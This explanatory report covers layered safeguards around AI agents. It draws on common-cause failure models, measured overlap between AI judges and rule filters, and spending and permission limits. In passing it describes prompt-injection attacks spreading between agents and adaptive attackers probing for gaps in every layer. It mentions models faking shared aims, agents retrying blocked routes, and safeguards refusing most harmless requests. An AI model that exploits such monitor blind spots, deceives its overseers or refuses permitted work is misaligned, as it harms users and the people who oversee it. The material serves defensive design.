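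The conditions favoured the attack. The researchers had tuned the planted text to each model, which took more than 4,000 trial jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna, and all the assistants in a simulation ran on the same model. Using several models might slow the spread. The main version of the attack also required assistants to contact an outside service, so strict limits on outgoing traffic would block it. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that agents pass to one another, found that some models objected to copying such content. Agents were most susceptible when they could edit a file that became part of their instructions each time they started.

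### When another agent adds a check

A second agent helps if it notices errors that the first one missed and acts on them. Suppose the retailer's agent makes a wrong merge 5% of the time and a checking agent catches 80% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of merges stay wrong. But suppose half of the wrong merges come from a misleading note in the database that also misleads the checker. The checker then misses all of those errors, and even if it still catches 80% of the others, 3% of merges stay wrong.

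Adding more agents can even make such an error more convincing. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a single error in the instructions of the first agent in a team and tracked how many others adopted it. An agent was more likely to adopt the error when several others repeated it. If each mention has a 30% chance of persuading an agent, three mentions have a 66% chance, even though all three come from the same mistake.

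Teams of agents often have information that would expose an error but don't use it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude examine 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. The study covers only failures, so it does not show how often teams catch errors and go on to succeed. It does show that several agents can read the same log without any of them taking responsibility for checking it.

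Zhou and colleagues found that sending another copy of corrupted evidence only repeated the error, while going back to the source could correct it. The retailer's checking agent should therefore look up both customers' original records instead of reading the first agent's summary, and should be able to stop the merge if the records don't match.

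## How much protection does reliability engineering expect from added layers?

A second check adds little if it fails in the same cases as the first. Engineers who design reactors, aircraft and chemical plants faced this problem long before AI agents existed, and they have ways to estimate how much protection each extra safeguard adds.

Reliability engineers distinguish series systems, where every part has to work, as in an old string of Christmas lights, from parallel systems, where one working part is enough, as in a hospital with both mains power and a generator. An agent's steps form a series system if a single dangerous action can cause the harm. Its safeguards form a parallel system, even though they check each action one after another, because an action does harm only if all of them miss it.

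The psychologist James Reason pictured safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening when the holes in all the slices line up. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* explains that some holes are active failures, such as an operator's slip, and others are latent, such as a poor design that managers approved years earlier. According to *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, the holes in Reason's picture open and close at random. This randomness fits accidents better than attacks, because an outsider who can keep sending emails to the furniture retailer's agent can search for a path through every slice.

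### Multiplying the layers

Suppose a company's agent has a 0.0001 chance of proposing a dangerous action at each step of a 1,000-step run. Without safeguards, 9.5% of runs would include at least one dangerous action. The company adds a rule filter, a model that reviews actions and a human reviewer, each of which misses 10% of dangerous actions.

The filter lets through 10% of them. If the reviewing model misses 10% of what remains, 1% get past both, and if the person also misses 10% of those, 0.1% get past all three. For k layers that miss independently, with miss rates q₁ to qₖ, the joint miss rate M is the product:

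M = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₖ

If p is the chance of a dangerous proposal at each step, the formula for n independent steps gives

P(harm) = 1 − (1 − pM)^n

With three layers, the agent does harm in about 1 run in 10,000.

Chemical companies use the same multiplication in layers of protection analysis. Suppose a storage tank would overfill once every ten years without protection, the operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten, and the automatic shut-off fails one time in 100. The tank would then overflow about once in 10,000 years, and the company compares that with the rate it will tolerate. The analyst may count a layer only if it is independent of the other layers and of the initial failure. If the tank overfills because a gauge fails, and the alarm relies on the same gauge, the analyst can't count the alarm.

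Safeguards around agents can easily break this rule. For example, a planted email could mislead both the agent and the reviewing model. If that happened in one run in 1,000 and the other layers also missed the resulting action, it would add ten times the total risk calculated above.

### When one cause defeats every layer

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines common-cause failures as multiple component failures from shared root causes. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* divides the shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, which exposes several components to that root cause. Two pressure sensors may both fail to detect a dangerous rise in pressure because solids have plugged the pipe they share, or because someone calibrated both wrongly. Other coupling factors include shared software, staff, procedures and location. For an agent's safeguards,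 they might be the same underlying model or the same misleading document.

K. N. Fleming introduced the most widely used model of such failures in 1975. It has one extra number, the beta factor β, which is the share of a part's failures that come from a common cause. Applied to layers that each miss a share q of dangerous actions, it splits q into two parts:

q = (1 − β)q + βq

The layers miss independently in the first part and all together in the second. The joint miss rate of k layers is therefore roughly

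M ≈ ((1 − β)q)^k + βq

With q at 10% and β at 0.1, three layers let through 0.09³ + 0.01, or about 1.07%, of dangerous actions. The agent now does harm in about 1 run in 930 instead of 1 in 10,000, although each layer still misses only 10% of dangerous actions.

| Layers | Harm if misses are independent | Harm if β is 0.01 | Harm if β is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 run in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
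| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 930 | 1 in 550 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,100 | 1 in 930 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 990 |
| 5 | 1 in a million | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The joint miss rate can never fall below βq, so adding layers to the first can reduce the risk by at most a factor of 1/β. When β is 0.1, that factor is ten, and three layers achieve most of that reduction. Two layers with a β of 0.01 are as good as three with a β of 0.1, so separating the layers can reduce the risk as much as adding another.

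A β of 0.1, or 10%, is high by industrial standards. Rausand and Lundteigen report that the checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives values from 0.5% to 5% for a safety system's logic units and from 1% to 10% for sensors and parts such as valves. An older checklist goes up to 30%. They also report complaints that the scores in IEC 61508 seem arbitrary and that many questions are ambiguous. These values describe industrial equipment, and researchers have only begun to measure how often safeguards around AI agents miss the same actions. If half of each layer's misses came from a shared cause, three layers would let harm through in 1 run in 200, which is still half as often as a single layer would.

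The model is pessimistic in assuming that a common cause always defeats every layer. A confusing document, for example, might fool two AI reviewers but have no effect on a rule that blocks all outgoing email. More detailed models give separate probabilities for a cause that defeats two layers, three layers and so on, but they need data that few operators have.

### The same layers on a longer run

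Layers reduce the chance of harm at each step, but the total risk still grows with the number of steps. In the example with β at 0.1, the layers reduce the hazard by a factor of about 93.

| Steps in the run | Harm with no layers | Three layers, β = 0.1 | Three independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.11% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 10% | 1% |

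With these three layers, a company could let its agent take about 93,000 steps at the same risk that 1,000 steps carried without them. But if the number of steps in a run doubled every 3.6 months, as the length of task that agents can finish does, and the chance of a dangerous proposal at each step stayed the same, the longer runs would cancel this benefit in about two years.

The chance of harm does level off if a caught action ends the run for good. Harm then requires every layer to miss the first dangerous action, because the agent can't propose another after being caught. The chance of harm in a run therefore cannot exceed the joint miss rate of 1.07%, even if the run was due to last 100,000 steps. The company loses this protection if it restarts the agent after each catch, since every restart gives the agent another chance to cause harm.

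### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Software engineers once hoped that versions of the same program written by separate teams would fail independently. A computer would run all the versions and accept the majority's answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 test cases before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random cases and compared the results with a heavily tested reference program.

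Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But more than one program failed on 1,255 of the million cases, compared with about 126 if their failures had been independent. Three or more failed on 704 cases, where independence would have produced fewer than one. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from California failed on every one of those cases.

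About half of all the faults occurred in at least two programs, although the students had not copied one another and Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was at fault. Four programmers had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not with the limited precision of the program's arithmetic. Others forgot one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

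Knight and Leveson caution that the result comes from one small problem and may not hold for others. They conclude only that a multi-version system may be less reliable than the product rule predicts, not that multiple versions are useless. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Les Hatton later found that multiple versions can bring useful gains even when they don't fail independently.

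### Why shared difficulty is enough

Programs can fail together even if their authors have nothing in common, because some problems are harder for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the consequences. Their argument carries over to safeguards. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen layer of some kind misses a particular dangerous action. It is low for an obvious action and high for a well-disguised one. Two layers chosen separately both miss that action with probability θ². Averaged over all dangerous actions, this gives

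P(both miss) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the product rule. The variance makes joint misses more common than this rule predicts, unless every action is equally hard to catch, in which case the variance is zero.

Suppose 80% of dangerous actions are plain and each layer misses 5% of them, while 20% are disguised and each layer misses 30%. Each layer then misses 10% overall. The variance of the miss rate across actions is 0.01, so two layers together miss 2% of the actions, twice the 1% that the product rule predicts. Three layers miss 0.55%, more than five times the predicted 0.1%. This happens even though no single event has disabled the layers and they are independent for any given action.

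The first layer misses 10% of the dangerous actions that reach it, the second 20% and the third 27.5%, because the earlier layers have already caught the easier cases. After three layers, 98% of the remaining dangerous actions are disguised, so a fourth layer of the same kind would cut the risk by a factor of only about 3.4 instead of ten. That is still better than in the beta-factor model, where a fourth layer adds almost nothing. Which model is closer to the truth depends on whether some actions are certain to get past every layer or are merely hard to catch.

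Eckhardt and Lee studied systems that run several versions of a program and take a majority vote. In one example, the average program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000, and the designers wanted the whole system to fail on fewer than one in a billion. If the versions had failed independently, five would have been enough, but the system needed 17. In another example, seven versions worked best and adding more made the system worse, because there were a few inputs that most programs got wrong. Layers avoid this danger because any one of them can block an action that all the others allow.

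Different methods may do better than separate teams using the same one. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams develop in different ways. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, give the result for two methods, A and B:

P(both miss) = (mean of θ for A) × (mean of θ for B) + covariance of the two

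If the actions that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative and the pair misses less than two independent layers would. Suppose the retailer combines a layer from the example above with one that misses 12% of the plain actions but only 2% of the disguised ones. The new layer also misses 10% overall. Together the two miss 0.6%, compared with 2% for two layers of the first kind. The covariance is rarely known in advance, and Popov and Littlewood think it is unlikely to be negative.

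The product rule is attractive partly because it requires less testing. A few hundred dangerous test actions can show that one layer misses about 10% of them, but showing that all the layers together have a very low miss rate takes far more. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for extremely low failure rates, no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent.

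### Safeguards that cause accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that an extra layer can do harm, not just fail to help. He was writing about systems whose parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and where one failure spreads too fast for people to step in. He held that serious accidents in such systems are bound to happen eventually, and that each new safety device adds parts that can interact with the rest. One of his cases was the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, where part of the fuel melted in 1966 after a piece of metal came loose and blocked the flow of coolant. The builders had added that piece late in the design as a safety measure.

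A reviewing model could cause trouble in a similar way, because it may need its own access to the retailer's files, and an attacker could then hijack the reviewer instead of the agent. If each layer causes harm of its own in 1 run in 10,000 and β is 0.1, adding a fourth layer raises the number of harmful runs per 10,000 from about 13.7 to about 14.1. People may also check less carefully when they know others are checking too.

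Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether the added complexity is worth it. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that Airbus used different software versions in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft, but Boeing decided against doing so for the 777. Keeping the versions separate would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which Boeing relied on to catch errors in the requirements. Both companies did use different processors.

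Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, were more hopeful than Perrow. They studied "high-reliability organisations", such as US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which run complex, fast-moving operations with few serious accidents. Crews on a carrier's flight deck train constantly and check one another's work, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. The researchers concluded that redundancy works when people look for small failures, report them without fear of blame and have the authority to act.

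Their evidence shows that accidents in such systems can be rare for long periods, which is hard to reconcile with the bleakest reading of Perrow. But they chose organisations with good records, so they could not show that the same habits would work elsewhere. An aircraft carrier's crew also repeats the same operations thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly, while a company may replace the model behind its agent every few months. For agents, these studies therefore give more support to a few layers that people test and practise with than to a long list of safeguards.

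### Which alignment techniques fail together?

Shared failures matter in training AI models as well as in the safeguards around them. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask which alignment techniques (methods to keep AI systems from causing harm) would fail under the same conditions. They point out that ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once only one time in 10 billion if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if they were perfectly correlated.

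They compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies now train models: training on people's ratings of a model's answers, training on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge that five conditions could defeat all three:

- AI abilities become very advanced or improve in sudden jumps.
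- Models learn early in training to pretend that they share their developers' aims.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- Judging an answer turns out to be about as hard as producing it.
- Models behave well in training but generalise in dangerous ways outside it.

A company that used all three techniques would thus have much less protection than their number suggests. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, with representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity directly. Debate might expose a model that is only pretending, and representation engineering could still work under several of the conditions that defeat debate. But they list both as vulnerable to dangerous generalisation, along with every other technique in their table except Scientist AI,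 a proposal for systems that explain and predict without pursuing goals. Such systems would probably be less capable, and companies would have little reason to build them.

Dung and Mai base these judgements on theory and call them exploratory, and the table doesn't show how likely each condition is. They also leave out filters and sandboxes, which do a different job from the techniques they cover. Training affects how often an agent proposes a dangerous action, while layers affect how many of those actions get through. One cause could still worsen both. For example, a model that only pretended to share its developers' aims might propose harmful actions more often and also choose the ones its reviewers were likely to miss.

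Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails under different conditions from the rest over a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions. In the example with three layers and a β of 0.1, adding a fourth layer that misses 10% of dangerous actions but shares the common cause of failure lowers the chance of harm from 1 in 930 runs to 1 in 990. A fourth layer that misses half of dangerous actions but does not share that cause lowers it to about 1 in 1,900.

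## Do the safeguards around AI agents fail independently?

If two reviewing models each miss about one in 10 dangerous actions, and miss them independently, about one in 100 gets past both. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested this with safeguards that check an agent's actions before they take effect, and found that about one in 20 dangerous actions got past both.

Yang tested five layers on 1,119 labelled actions. Of these, 560 were dangerous enough to block and 379 were harmless. The other 180 deserved only a warning, and Yang left them out of the error rates. One layer used fixed rules to search each action's text for suspicious patterns. The other four were AI models acting as judges: Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, and one model from OpenAI. The judges did not see the human-written description of each action, because it could give away the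 answer.

Claude Haiku and Claude Opus each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions (10.5%). If their errors had been independent, about 6 actions would have got past both (1.1%), but 29 did (5.2%). In the beta-factor model, that much overlap requires a β (the share of failures with a common cause) of about 46%, compared with at most 10% in the IEC 61508 checklist.

The rules alone missed 75 dangerous actions (13.4%), more than either of those judges did. But only 7 actions (1.3%) got past both the rules and Claude Opus, close to the 8 (1.4%) expected if the two failed independently.

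### Counting equivalent layers

Yang expresses these results as a number of equivalent independent layers. When k independent layers each miss a share q of dangerous actions, the joint miss rate M is q^k, so k = ln M / ln q. Real layers have different miss rates, so Yang replaces q with their geometric mean, g. For two layers, g is the square root of the product of their miss rates. The count is

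n = ln M / ln g

For Claude Haiku and Claude Opus, M is 0.0518 and g is 0.1054, so n = −2.96 / −2.25 = 1.32. For the rules and Claude Opus, M is 0.0125 and g is √(0.134 × 0.105) = 0.119, so n = −4.38 / −2.13 = 2.06. Adding Claude Haiku to Claude Opus contributed about a third of an independent layer, while adding the rules contributed a full one. Any two of the four judges were equivalent to 1.21–1.57 independent layers, and the rules with any one judge were equivalent to 1.80–2.13.

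The count can be misleading when one layer is much weaker than the other. Yang tried another set of rules, which missed 85.7% of dangerous actions. Those rules and a judge would together count as 1.83 to 1.88 layers even if the rules stopped nothing that the judge missed. The actual counts of 1.91 to 1.97 are therefore little evidence of independence.

Seven joint misses are also too few to prove that the main rules and Claude Opus err independently. The 95% interval for their joint miss rate runs from 0.5% to 2.6%, so the true rate could be nearly twice the predicted rate. None of the four pairs of rules and judge met the standard Yang had set in advance for declaring them independent.

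The result was weaker on 558 risky commands collected by another team. Yang used a scale on which 0 means that the layers' misses overlap as much as possible and 1 means that the layers miss independently. The rules paired with a judge scored 0.86 to 1.10 on the original actions but 0.43 to 0.49 on the other team's commands, most of which every layer missed. Pairs of judges still overlapped more, scoring 0.11 to 0.19.

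### What a layer adds to the others

Suppose the furniture retailer already has three judges and can add one more layer. Yang compared adding the rules with adding the fourth judge, for each of the four possible trios of judges. If a dangerous action is counted once for every trio that missed it, the rules caught 86 of the missed actions and the fourth judge caught 22. On their own, though, the rules missed more dangerous actions than three of the four judges did. A retailer that chose the layer with the best individual score could easily have picked the less useful one.

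Improving one layer may also leave the combined protection unchanged. When Yang added a pack of rules for cloud services, the rules' own miss rate fell by 20%. But the judges were already catching the additional actions the pack caught, so the joint miss rate stayed the same. As a result, a larger share of the rules' remaining misses were ones the judges also missed.

Independence is also not enough if a layer doesn't detect the danger. The rules missed only about 6% of dangerous actions in two of Yang's three collections, but they missed 46 of 87 (52.9%) in the third. That collection covered cloud services, user identities and automated software builds, which the standard rules were not written for. A layer with that miss rate lets through about half of what the other layer misses, even if the two err independently. On one of the first two collections, pairing a judge with the rules worked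 better than pairing two judges in all 12 of Yang's comparisons, but on the third it worked better in only one. The retailer would therefore need to test its rules on the database and email actions its own agent takes.

### When a layer sends the decision to a person

A layer could also return "review", which means sending the action to a person. OpenAI's model did so for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, compared with 2 to 17 for the other judges and 3 for the rules. If "review" counts as a catch, OpenAI's model missed 1.4% of dangerous actions, by far the best result of any judge. Its miss rate rises to 9.8%, which is ordinary among the judges, if "review" counts as a miss because nobody is there to respond.

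Counting "review" as a catch reversed five of Yang's conclusions, each time making the OpenAI model look better. It also changes how four judges compare with the rules and with a single judge.

| Layers | Joint misses out of 560 if "review" is a catch | Equivalent layers | Joint misses if "review" is a miss | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 29 | 1.32 | 35 | 1.32 |
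| Claude Opus and OpenAI's model | 6 | 1.40 | 27 | 1.34 |
| All four judges | 5 | 1.79 | 19 | 1.65 |
| Rules and Claude Opus | 7 | 2.06 | 7 | 2.09 |
| Rules and Claude Haiku | 9 | 1.94 | 14 | 1.86 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 2.25 | 2 | 2.77 |

With a perfect human reviewer, the four judges together miss fewer dangerous actions than the rules and Claude Opus do, but without a reviewer they miss almost three times as many. Real reviewers fall in between, so a company can't calculate its joint miss rate without knowing how well its staff review the actions they receive.

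Ties between judges create a similar problem. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), four AI judges decided whether agents had handled customer service conversations successfully, and split two against two on 27% of them. On retail tasks, counting ties as rejections measured the gap between two agents to within 0.5 percentage points, while counting ties as acceptances exaggerated it by 8.3 points. The judges' biases pointed in different directions and partly cancelled, which can make a panel more accurate than its members.

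### Do models from different companies make different mistakes?

Using judges from different companies added little independence in Yang's test, which included a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 431 of the dangerous actions. The DeepSeek judge and any one of the other judges together amounted to between 1.26 and 1.43 layers, hardly more than the 1.21 to 1.32 for two Claude models. The DeepSeek judge and the rules together amounted to about 1.8.

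Other studies have found the same overlap on other kinds of work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This is only indirect evidence about safeguards, because two judges that wrongly approve a dangerous action always give the same wrong answer. Their independence depends on whether they err on the same actions.

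*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured that kind of overlap, though not with dangerous actions. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer for each of the 1,000 items. All nine models were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

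If the average correlation between the judges' errors is φ, then k judges are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, this gives 2.18. Five judges already give 1.96, so the last four add very little. The majority of the panel was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

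Kohli's formula applies to judges that vote, and Yang's applies to layers that can each block an action alone. A panel in which any judge can object misses less. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of Kohli's items, while the best single judge was wrong on 28.2%. By Yang's formula, the nine judges count as about 2.6 layers. But letting any judge block an action would also cause many more false alarms, because one mistaken objection would stop a harmless action.

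Choosing different models can still reduce the overlap. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the average error correlation between leading models from different providers was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. But between a leading model and an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run, it was only 0.07. The open-weight judges were less accurate, so the retailer would be accepting a less accurate judge to get less correlated errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) used simple detectors that read a model's internal activity, and found that pairing different model families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26.

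Yang's judges were all general-purpose chat models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested two specialised models that grade work against a set of criteria, and found that their errors were also correlated with those of ordinary language models. Adding a specialised judge may therefore not provide enough independence. The rules in Yang's study don't interpret actions at all, which is probably why they miss different actions from the judges.

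### Seven layers around a chat model

Before Yang's study, the closest measurement came from *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), which tested how often seven layered safeguards around a chat model failed to stop harmful requests. The paper's November revision makes it much less clear that the safeguards share weaknesses than it seemed from the August version, which reported correlations between pairs of safeguards ranging from 0.30 to 0.75.

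The revised correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 for the 15 pairs that did not include the strongest safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked the model several times without any safeguards. The correlation between these runs averaged 0.62, because the same harmful requests tended to succeed each time. No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above that level. The safeguards' failures were far from independent, but the test could not show that the safeguards themselves caused the correlation.

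Most of the seven safeguards also did very little. Attacks succeeded on 74% of harmful requests without any safeguard, and five of the safeguards, each used alone, left that rate between 72% and 75%. On a shared set of 800 attack prompts, four safeguards almost always passed on the model's answer unchanged. Two safeguards that never intervene will always fail together, so a high correlation between their failures shows only that neither is working.

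The strongest safeguard, a separate model that screens requests and answers, cut the success rate to 3.0%. All seven safeguards together cut it to 2.3%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But the seven together refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with 26% for the screening model alone. Some of those refusals came from interactions between the safeguards, since the combination refused 23 of 100 harmless requests that every safeguard had let through when tested alone.

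Testing the safeguards separately also underestimated how often attacks would succeed. Without the screening model, 47% of harmful requests got past every one of the other six safeguards when the researchers attacked them one at a time. When they attacked all six as a single system, 57% of requests succeeded. In the August version, separate testing had overestimated the risk, predicting a 19% success rate when no attacks succeeded. The researchers had since changed how they ran the tests, so even the direction of the error can depend on the method.

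### How much does shared difficulty explain?

Some overlap in what the safeguards miss is inevitable because some dangerous actions are harder to recognise than others, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for software. Three of the studies estimated how much of the overlap is due to these differences in difficulty, and their estimates range from 7% to 83%.

| Study | How it measured difficulty | Share explained |
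|---|---|---|
| Alotaibi and Ahmed | How often attacks succeeded with no safeguard | 71% or 83%, depending on the calculation |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed, with a more resistant chat model | The same | 34% |
| Yang, pairs of judges | How often other layers missed the same action | 32% to 62% |
| Kohli | How much people disagreed about the answer | 7%, or 13.5% with finer groups |

The percentages are not directly comparable because the studies explain different things. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain the correlation between safeguards, Yang explains the joint misses beyond those expected if failures were independent, and Kohli explains a panel's shortfall in accuracy. The studies also measure difficulty differently. If a researcher calls an action hard because other AI judges miss it, a blind spot common to all AI judges will look like difficulty. Using human disagreement to measure difficulty avoids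 this, but an item that people find easy may still be hard for every model.

Yang's estimate of how many extra joint misses difficulty explains depends on how difficulty is measured. The share was 54% when Yang used two other judges to measure difficulty and counted "review" as a catch. It fell to 32% when Yang added the rules to the measure, because the rules' misses are a poor guide to which actions judges find hard. Yang concludes that the data are not enough to determine the true share.

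Yang also tested a more specific possible cause, whether disguised commands fooled several judges at once. Among actions of similar difficulty, disguised commands got past two judges together less often than plain ones did. The numbers were small, with at most three joint misses per pair of judges in the narrower category of disguise, so this does not rule out some other shared weakness.

Claude Haiku and Claude Opus both missed 29 of the dangerous actions. That joint miss rate of 5.2% is the same whatever the cause, but the cause affects which safeguard a company should add next. If those actions are hard only for language models, rules or a person may catch them. If they are hard for any reviewer because the danger depends on facts that the action doesn't reveal, the company would do better to give its reviewers more information or take away the agent's permission to act.

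### What a calculated miss rate is worth

In the earlier example, an agent takes 1,000 steps, each with a 0.0001 chance of proposing a dangerous action. For Claude Haiku and Claude Opus, multiplying their separate miss rates gives harm in about 1 run in 900, but their measured joint miss rate gives about 1 in 190. For the rules and Claude Opus, multiplication gives about 1 in 700, close to the measured rate's 1 in 800. Multiplication is therefore a reasonable first guess for layers that work very differently, but it seriously understates the risk for two AI judges.

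Even a measured miss rate can quickly go out of date. Yang asked for Claude Opus 5, but an older version answered in 50 of 112 batches, and usually only the log of which model had responded showed the change. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a later run, but it raised false alarms on 76 of the 379 harmless actions, compared with 4 for Sonnet 5. The overlap was more stable than the miss rates. When Yang repeated the test with fixed versions and counted "review" as a miss, two judges came to 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and the rules with a judge came to 1.88 to 2.18.

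Attackers who adapt to a defence do much better than fixed tests suggest. Yang's fixed set of actions was not chosen to get past these particular layers. The rules and Claude Opus both missed 7 of the 560 actions, a joint miss rate of 1.3%. But an attacker who discovered one of those 7 could repeat it, and the layers might then miss nearly every attempt.

A layer's strength can also change with the attacker. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's main test, the screening model let through 3% of attacks. It let through 19% when they used another kind of automated attack, even though that attack made only a thirtieth as many attempts. A joint miss rate calculated from the first figure would be far too low for the second kind of attack. Against deliberate attacks, a company should treat its calculated rate as a best case.

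The rate is more informative about an agent's mistakes, because an agent that makes a mistake usually isn't searching for gaps in the safeguards. But if an agent tries another route whenever it is blocked, its later attempts are a search for gaps and no longer a random sample of dangerous actions. The layers may miss these attempts more often than they did in testing.

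## Can limits on access cap the damage an agent can do?

Filters, reviewing models and human approval make harm less likely, but when they all miss a dangerous action, the damage depends on what the agent has permission to do. With a read-only login, a spending limit or an isolated machine, each mistake can do less damage, even if the agent goes wrong just as often.

According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, but the possible damage has grown with the agents' abilities and access. The model that reviews commands in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, still misses about 17% of the actions in which Claude oversteps. If a missed action deletes a database, the loss is as large as it would have been without the reviewer.

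### A $500 limit over many runs

Suppose the furniture retailer has an agent that orders supplies, and 1% of its runs include a mistaken order. Without a limit, 90% of the mistaken orders cost $200, 9% cost $2,000 and 1% cost $100,000. One version of the agent pays from an account where the retailer always keeps $100,000 available. The other can spend at most $500 per run, so a mistake that would have cost more costs $500.

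| | 10 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one mistaken order | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| Expected loss, open account | $136 | $1,360 | $13,600 |
| Expected loss, $500 per run | $23 | $230 | $2,300 |
| Largest possible loss, open account | $1 million | $10 million | $100 million |
| Largest possible loss, $500 per run | $5,000 | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Largest possible loss, $500 per run and $2,000 in total | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

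The per-run limit leaves the number of mistakes unchanged but cuts the expected loss by 83%. Most of the expected loss from the open account comes from the $100,000 orders, yet the agent has only a 9.5% chance of placing even one over 1,000 runs. The retailer could easily use the open account for months, see only small losses and underestimate the risk.

Even with a limit per run, the largest possible loss grows with the number of runs. The chance that independent mistakes would cost the retailer more than $10,000 over 1,000 runs is less than 0.2%. But if a supplier's price list contains a planted instruction and the agent reads the list every time, all 1,000 runs could waste the full $500, for a total loss of $500,000. Only a limit on the total across runs rules out a loss of that size.

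A limit across runs also counts spending on good orders. If a normal run spends $40, a $2,000 limit stops the agent after 50 runs, so the retailer has to keep renewing the limit. If it renews automatically every week, losses can again add up, by as much as $2,000 a week. Having someone check the orders before each renewal keeps the loss between checks to at most $2,000. All the runs must also draw on a single total. If 100 runs start together and each is checked against the full $2,000, they could spend $50,000 between them.

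Rate limits apply the same idea to actions by allowing, for example, only 200 edited records a day or 50 emails an hour. They cap the damage in each period and give staff time to notice a problem, but they do not cap the total damage over time.

### Permissions and credentials

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions its current task requires. The retailer would start with no access, then let the agent read the customer table and change the address column, but not delete anything or use any other table. Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, similarly lets a user share a folder as read-only, as writable, or as writable without deletion.

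Access limits should be in the software that carries out an agent's actions, because a model may not follow limits in its instructions. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, attacks could make four of a system's six agents act outside their roles when the limits were only in the instructions. The paper proposes fixing each agent's tools by role, so that an agent that looks up documents cannot run code, and one that runs code cannot open compliance databases.

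Permission to use a service can still be too broad. The security coalition CoSAI describes a gym's agent whose permissions named which service it could call but not whose reservations it could act on. CoSAI recommends that each permission specify who is acting, what they may do, to which resource and under what conditions. When one agent delegates work to another, the second should never receive wider permissions than the first.

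Passwords and access keys need limits too. The safest arrangement keeps the user's main login outside the agent's environment. At the start of a session, a trusted program issues a token, a temporary key with only a few permissions. The token soon expires, and the company can cancel it sooner without changing the user's login. Cowork uses session tokens like this, which Anthropic can revoke separately. Still, someone who steals a one-hour token may have enough time to copy a whole database, so narrow permissions matter as much as an early expiry.

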